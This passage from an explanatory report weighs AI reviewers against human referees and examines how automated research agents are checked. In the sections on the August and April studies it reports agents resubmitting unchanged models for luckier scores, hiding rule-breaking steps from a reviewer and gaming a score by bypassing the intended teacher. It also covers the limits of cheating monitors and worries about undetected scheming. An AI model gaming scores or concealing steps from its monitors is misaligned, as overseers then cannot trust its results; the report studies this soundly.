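The panel's effective size is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), the number of independent reviewers that would have the same variance. Eight reviewers with *r* = 0.3 have an effective size of 8/3.1, or about 2.6.

| Correlation between errors | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Eight reviewers | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10 |
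| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent reviewers, where *r* is the correlation between the reviewers' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, even a hundred models are equivalent to fewer than 3.4 independent ones. Eight reviewers at that correlation are equivalent to 2.6, and three with a correlation of 0.1 are almost as good. Wei and colleagues found a similar 2.4 to 3.0, but they compared models with human reviewers, whose errors are also correlated and may be larger or smaller than a model's.

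A panel's effective size matters most when a system uses the panel's scores to choose among many candidates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses this case. For example, a research agent might write 20 equally good proposals and run the one with the highest average score. Suppose each reviewer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and are independent from one proposal to the next. With a single reviewer, the winner's score will be 1.87 points too high on average, as it was for the best of 20 training runs in the earlier example. Eight reviewers with independent errors would reduce this to 0.66 points, but eight whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to 1.16.

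### When every reviewer misses the same flaw

The effective size describes an average of scores. For a panel to catch a confound, at least one reviewer has to notice it, and the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often that happens. The table shows three invented panels of three reviewers, each checking 80 flawed experiments.

| Flaws missed by | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
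|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly one reviewer | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Exactly two reviewers | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| All three reviewers | 0 | 10 | 20 |

In every panel, each reviewer misses 40 of the 80 flaws and each pair shares 20 misses, as expected if they missed flaws independently. The correlation is therefore zero and the effective size is three for all the panels, yet Panel A catches every flaw and Panel C misses a quarter of them. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge this limit of their own formula, which they don't offer as an estimate of how often all the judges fail together.

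A small experiment with real models illustrates how sharing the same input could make models fail together more often, even if their average failure rate barely changes. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight models corrupted records to repair. In one condition all eight got the same corrupted version, and in the other each got a version drawn separately. The average failure rate was 59.2% with separate versions and 59.9% with a shared one, but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Reviewers of a paper are in a similar position to the models in the shared condition, since they all read the same account of the experiment.

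Agreement among the reviewers doesn't show that they are right. If eight models each give a paper 8 out of 10, the paper may deserve that score, or it may deserve a 5 because all eight missed a confound. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as the result of running the missing control. A stronger model's verdict is a weaker check than that result, because any error in the verdict looks exactly like an error that the whole panel shares.

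### Pooling comments instead of scores

Averaging can also hide a flaw that one reviewer found. If one of eight reviewers notices the unequal tuning and lowers its score by four points, the average drops by only half a point. An editor who reads all the comments would see the objection, but would also have to read every false alarm.

The next table shows this trade-off for three independent reviewers, each with the 60% recall and 30% false-alarm rate assumed in an earlier example.

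| Rule for flagging an experiment | Recall | False-alarm rate | A flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Any of the three objects | 94% | 66% | 1.4 |
| At least two object | 65% | 22% | 3.0 |
| All three object | 22% | 3% | 8.0 |

Requiring two objections gives higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single reviewer. If the three reviewers always made the same errors, every row would match the first, and the panel would cost three times as much with no benefit. Real panels fall somewhere between fully independent and identical errors.

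A vote also requires the models to recognise a good criticism. Zubeldia and colleagues used two panels of models from three developers to mark AI reviews. When the models had a list of the planted errors and only had to decide whether a review mentioned them, their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or higher. When they had to decide whether a criticism of an unaltered paper was justified, the correlation fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Some of this disagreement may reflect the independence a panel needs, and some is probably noise.

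A panel can include simple programs as well as language models. In Dong's test on faulty data tables, one such program and GPT-5.6 Terra together caught 112 of 140, close to the 114 we would expect if their misses were independent.

### Do different reviewers raise the same criticisms?

Reviews by language models are less varied than reviews by people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann et al., 2026) compared human and AI-generated reviews for ICLR 2026 and found a "hivemind effect" among the AI reviewers. They agreed too much with each other about the same paper, and their reviews of different papers were too similar. Authors can also rewrite papers to get higher scores from AI reviewers.

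Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured the overlap between reviewers one criticism at a time. They collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts, with access to any code and supplementary files. They counted two criticisms as the same if both raised the same objection to the same part of the paper.

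The researchers paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, about 3% from two human reviewers and 5% from one of each. The difference in review length exaggerates this gap. The AI reviewers could list at most five points and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. If two reviewers share one point, that makes one matching pair in 16 when each lists four points, but one in 81 when each lists nine.

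The share of a human reviewer's criticisms that someone else also raised is easier to interpret:

| Other reviewers | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| One other human | 44% | 26% |
| One AI reviewer | 64% | 27% |
| Three AI reviewers | 83% | 46% |

One AI reviewer is therefore about as likely as a second human reviewer to repeat a human reviewer's criticisms. If the three models missed criticisms independently, together they would catch about 61% of them. They tend to miss the same ones, so the actual figure is around 15 points lower. The models usually looked at the right part of the paper but often raised a different objection. With a confound, for example, a model might criticise a table comparing two methods for lacking error bars but not mention how the baseline was tuned.

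Some of this overlap may come from how hard the flaws are to find rather than from similarity between the models. Every reviewer is more likely to catch an obvious flaw than an obscure one, so their successes and failures coincide even if they work independently. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, studied almost 28,000 test items that many models had answered. The median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.50. After adjusting for each item's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was about zero.

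Adjusting for item difficulty doesn't make a panel of models any safer. The adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so an item that every model gets wrong because of a shared misconception counts as hard. Adding a person to the panel won't help much if the item is also hard for people.

The 5% overlap between human and AI criticisms suggests that a human reviewer usually adds something different. Kim, Yoon and colleagues conclude that replacing one of three human reviewers with a model would hardly reduce the variety of a panel, but replacing all three would reduce it. Models also add something to a human panel, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart and experts judged 82% of those to be correct.

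Human reviewers may also be losing some of their independence. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that conference reviews of the same paper have become more alike in both content and wording. Reviewers' use of language models could be one cause, so an editor who adds a person to the panel may get another model's opinion. The study can't establish how much of the change is due to language models.

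### How many planted errors do human referees find?

Medical journals tested their referees with planted errors long before language models could review a paper. *Keep calm and carry on* describes the best-known experiment, which used reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers that had already been accepted. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, a recall of 29% to 33%.

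In an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors, none of about 300 reviewers found more than five. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that no reviewer in such studies found every error and some found none.

These counts probably understate what the referees noticed. One participant in the earlier test later wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the authors wanted more. That review would have scored three out of eight, though its verdict was right. A referee who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue, whereas a model usually continues until it reaches the length limit.

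Several referees together find more errors than one. If each finds 29% to 33% of the errors and their misses are independent, three will find 64% to 70%. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. We can't compare this figure directly with the recall of AI reviewers in the benchmarks described earlier, because those used different papers and errors.

### Are AI reviews now better than human ones?

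King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat strong human ones on every measure they could construct. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers. In one condition, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools.

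In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 compared AI and human reviews in pairs, without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

The unanimous result could partly reflect a bias toward AI writing, which a judge from another model family can share. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews still came out ahead. The editors' judgments also favored the AI reviews, though there were only 30 judgments.

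King and Worthington also cite two comparisons from medical journals, with opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know the source of each review rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because one review can be clearer and more useful than another but cover fewer of the paper's problems.

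In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of the 82 papers. In the table, a useful criticism is one that was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Useful criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
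| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful than of the best human reviewers', but the humans raised about twice as many useful criticisms in total. Because the models were limited to five points, this comparison can't show which would have found more with equal space. The limit clearly reduced the models' coverage, since in a later test GPT-5.4 matched 27% of the best human criticisms when limited to five points and 42% when limited to fifteen.

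### A good review can miss the confound

These studies measure three things: agreement with human reviewers, review quality and the number of flaws found. Suppose three models review the paper from the tuning example, in the version that reports the unequal tuning. Suppose also that its human reviewers missed this flaw and complained about an unclear figure and some missing citations.

| Invented review | Agreement with the human reviewers | Likely quality rating | Finds the confound |
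|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the figure and the citations | High | Average | No |
| Gives detailed, well-supported advice on other points | Low | High | No |
| Says only that the baseline needs equal tuning | Low | Low | Yes |

Only the last review would stop a false result, yet it would score badly on both of the more common measures. The usual test has been agreement with human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models rated accepted ICLR papers higher than rejected ones, which a model could do without spotting any particular flaw. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) criticises this focus on imitation and proposes testing instead whether reviewers find planted contradictions.

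Wei and colleagues measured agreement. Recall in the benchmark that Kim, Yoon and colleagues built from their data also measures agreement, because the answer key consists of good criticisms by human reviewers. King and Worthington measured quality. The *BMJ* experiments counted how many planted flaws reviewers found, but tested only people. So none of these studies shows whether a panel of models would catch more confounds than a panel of people.

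The scientists' written comments in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues are the closest thing to evidence about confounds. They most often praised the models for statistical and methodological rigour, in 45 comments. The models noticed missing validation sets and data wrongly treated as independent, which human reviewers often missed. Another 28 comments praised the models for reading the code, where they sometimes found data leakage or a method that differed from the one in the paper. One expert admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes too long. A person can delegate that work to an agent, though, and in the small study described earlier, people with an audit agent found more planted errors than people without one.

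The scientists' most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing details that collaborations in that field usually keep internal. In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction, with an equation.

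A person who knows the field would avoid many of these false alarms and could tell whether a baseline's settings came from careful earlier tuning. But knowing what is normal can also lead a reviewer to miss a confound. If most papers compare a tuned method with an untuned baseline, an experienced referee may no longer object, while a reviewer who ignores the custom might ask for a tuned baseline.

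## How do laboratories and conferences review research done by agents?

Anthropic has published two studies of its own research agents. In the later one, monitors enforce rules about data and compare each write-up with its code, and a separate program scores the result. The monitors have no rule about whether an experiment's design supports its conclusion, so a confounded experiment could pass all their checks. Conferences have tried AI reviews on a much larger scale, but mostly on papers by people. One conference, AAAI, measured how many planted flaws its AI reviewer found, but not how often it criticised sound work.

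### From proposal to score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents retrain small language models to remove unwanted behaviour. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten kinds of behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents tackled each behaviour for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research that four other agents had written. Each attempt had six steps:

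1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, ranks a few ideas and picks one.
2. It writes a short paper on the method, the data and the training settings, and explains why the method should work. The system freezes this paper before any results exist, so the agent can't change its explanation to fit the score.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code against rules about data. Another monitor compares the code with the paper.
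4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and checks that its general abilities have not collapsed. The agent never sees the test questions.
6. The agent posts its score and code to a shared forum and begins the next attempt in a new session.

For each benchmark, the scoring program calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new model has closed:

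(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so it is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. An agent that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 60% with an arithmetic mean, but it scores zero with a geometric mean. This makes it harder to win by exploiting a weakness in one benchmark.

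The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. These figures are probably a little high because each winner is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one more benchmark hidden for each behaviour, in files the agents' user account could not open. The top method beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten behaviours.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Because it could no longer fairly test the methods they chose, they tested those with Petri, an automated audit in which one language model questions another and judges its behaviour. The chosen methods improved almost every result. Using a separate test after selection guards well against post-hoc selection, the clearest failure in the older agents that Luo and colleagues tested.

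### What the monitors leave out

Under the data monitor's rules, the agent may not train the small model on output from itself or another frontier model, use benchmark data in any form, or generate data with a larger model. The other monitor rejects a method if the code differs materially from the paper, or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the training. The agent needs new approval if it edits the code.

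In the tuning example, the second monitor could catch an agent that misreports its tuning, but it would have no reason to stop one that openly plans to tune the methods unequally.

The best method against deception combined six kinds of training examples and closed 82% of the gap. In its paper, the agent attributed this result to pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The score shows that the combination works, but not that the pairs matter. An ablation without the pairs would test this, but no step in the procedure requires one.

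Some parts of these methods may well be unnecessary. More complex methods scored higher, but later methods in each run were both more complex and better, so the stage of the run was a confound. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. They found the confound in their own analysis, and neither monitor was assigned to look for confounds.

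The check on general abilities is statistically weak because it fails a model only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lies entirely below the interval for the original model. On the instruction-following test, a model's score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points for it to fail. All ten winning methods lowered this score, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points, yet all ten passed.

An ordinary significance test would have been stricter. If two scores have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, but requiring the intervals not to overlap treats it as twice as large. Dividing the threshold by √2 lowers it to about 8 to 9 points, so all five of the larger drops would have been significant. Chen and colleagues report these drops and acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers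 Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that the methods preserved general capability, which they changed to "largely preserving" in the later version.

### Monitoring for cheating

After each run, another monitor searched the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every case the monitor flagged. The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which is a form of post-hoc selection. Some agents also tried to hide a rule-breaking step from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 excluded runs reached the top three for its behaviour.

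The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the judge, and a model may miss errors that it would make itself. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. This reason for optimism doesn't apply to confounds that the agent hasn't noticed, since it won't mention them in its reasoning.

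### A near-perfect score that didn't transfer

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, from April, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

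This comparison doesn't show how much better the agents' method is than the older ones. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and could get a score for each idea, while the two people spent their week on four existing methods. The agents' method was therefore tuned far more, as in the image classifier example. The result shows that agents can find a high-scoring method for about $18,000.

The best method also worked on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but scored only 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and found no statistically significant improvement. The gain was 0.5 points, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic suspects that the way Sonnet 4 expresses its preferences may be part of the reason. It also notes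 that it tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, and that agents tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they work with.

A reviewer could see from the paper that the agents had developed the method on a single pair of small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The weaker results on code were another warning. A good reviewer would have said that the evidence did not support a claim about production models, and asked for a test on a second pair. That objection would have correctly limited the claim, but it would not have predicted whether the method would transfer, because the same reviewer would have raised it against a method that later transferred perfectly.

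The code and logs would not have helped much more, because they record only what happened with the small models. Someone had to run the experiment to find out whether the method would work on Sonnet 4. Despite the failure there, the 0.97 may be a valid result for the small models, in which case the problem was generalisation and not a confound.

The researchers in the August study tested for this problem. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used, but when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. Claude Sonnet 5 also retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version. The 65% figure is probably somewhat high, because it is the best of more than 50 attempts and was measured with the same audit the agent was optimising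 for.

### Can a benchmark replace judgement?

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could be dangerously wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They are concerned about laboratories using such research to estimate whether the next model is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

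Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement about this is systematically flawed. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will be the ones people are worst at noticing. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and can produce more work than anyone has time to check. In most fields later research corrects such errors, but in this one the first sign of an error could be a dangerous model already in use.

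Even correct studies can mislead if they share an assumption. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance that a model is scheming at 20%, and the model then passes ten studies. Suppose also that a harmless model always passes, while a scheming model passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.02%. If there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes every time, the estimate falls only to about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the estimate for independent studies. A confound common to all ten studies would have the same effect.

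Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their task is safer. In the earlier version of their study, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works. In the later version, they changed the quoted phrase to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

The reply is partly right. An agent can't raise its score by writing a persuasive paper, and the hidden benchmark makes it hard to succeed by overfitting. But people still have to decide what the scores mean. They set the rule that allowed the drops in instruction-following. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it. This bypassed the weak teacher, so the score no longer measured whether a weak model can teach a strong one. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but a system that relied only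 on the score would have accepted it.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They agree with Bowkis and colleagues on the second point.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more undetected errors from agents than from people, but they don't measure either rate. The trial on Sonnet 4 shows that an ordinary experiment can sometimes reveal a problem at little risk. Most confounds in machine learning can be revealed this way, since a laboratory can run the missing control if someone thinks of it. Their argument is strongest where the decisive test would be dangerous or impossible.

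### The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer

Anthropic's studies cover only its own agents, not how OpenAI or Google DeepMind check experiments by theirs. Sakana AI and its partners have described the reviewer inside The AI Scientist. It writes five reviews of a finished paper, then acts as an area chair and decides whether to accept it. Yamada and colleagues validated it by comparing its verdicts with the ICLR conference's actual decisions on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a separate set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training.

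They report balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the rejected papers that it rejects. It was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones. The human figure, from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, was also 66%. These similar averages conceal opposite tendencies:

| Reviewer | Rejected papers that it also rejects | Accepted papers that it rejects |
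|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 83% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 55% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 48% | 17% |

The automated reviewer is much more lenient than the human reviewers. It accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, so its acceptances are weaker evidence of quality than human ones, although its rejections are more informative. The human figures come from another conference with different papers, so the comparison is approximate.

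As with the other tests of agreement, these figures don't show whether the reviewer can find confounds. The test of the system's first version didn't show this either. *The AI Scientist* (2024) compared a reviewer based on GPT-4o with decisions on 500 ICLR papers and found 70% accuracy, against 73% for people.

Yamada and colleagues used an AI reviewer to measure The AI Scientist's progress. Scores rose when the system used newer models or more computing power, and the researchers concluded that its papers were getting better. But newer models also write better, which can raise an AI reviewer's score by itself, so writing quality is a possible confound in the comparison between models. One control would be to have a single model write up all the experiments.

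The researchers also submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The researchers had picked the three from a larger set, and in their own review they judged that none met the standard of the main conference.

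### An AI review for every AAAI paper

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used GPT-5. It examined each paper in five stages, including one on baselines, datasets, metrics and statistical evidence. It could run code to check calculations, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and cost less than a dollar per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

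To measure detection, the researchers had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference.

| Type of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and main argument | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance and related work | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

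Most confounds would fall under the evaluation category, where the system found three quarters of the errors. This is encouraging, but the category also includes other problems with the evidence. OpenAI models both planted the errors and reviewed the papers, so the test may leave out kinds of flaws that these models tend not to generate. The test included no sound papers, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate.

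The system's significance stage detected 53% of significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. A pipeline that passes on only the final review would lose the omitted errors, so it may be worth saving the notes from each stage.

A survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses about AI and human reviews. Of those who answered about the AI reviews, 54% found them useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews for identifying technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and gave too much weight to minor issues. About half of the committee members who responded agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. People chose whether to respond, and the survey recorded their opinions about errors without checking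 whether those opinions were correct.

Agents4Science, a venue for papers with AI agents as their main authors, let AI scores decide which papers advanced, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). That paper proposes a compromise in which an AI reviewer screens out some submissions before people read them but doesn't rank the rest. Its analysis assumes the AI reviewer is as accurate as one full review, which would need testing before a conference relied on it.

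### What the ICML experiment can't show

In 2026, the ICML conference ran a randomised experiment that varied whether its human reviewers could use language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) compares a complete ban with a policy that let reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Of the papers whose authors accepted either policy, 1,686 were randomly moved to the ban and 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy.

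Banning reviewers from using language models made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Many reviewers broke the rules, which may have weakened any effect. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to using one in a forbidden way.

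The researchers did not measure whether reviewers found more flaws, and similar scores don't show whether they did. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Suppose a fifth of submissions have a serious flaw, and access to a language model raises the share of reviewers who notice it from 1% to 10%. If each reviewer who notices the flaw lowers their score by two points, the average score over all papers falls by only 0.036 points (0.2 × 0.09 × 2). The margin of error was about 0.07 points in a second comparison, between reviews of the same papers under the two policies. Reviewers could therefore have become ten times as likely to notice a serious flaw without a detectable change in the scores.
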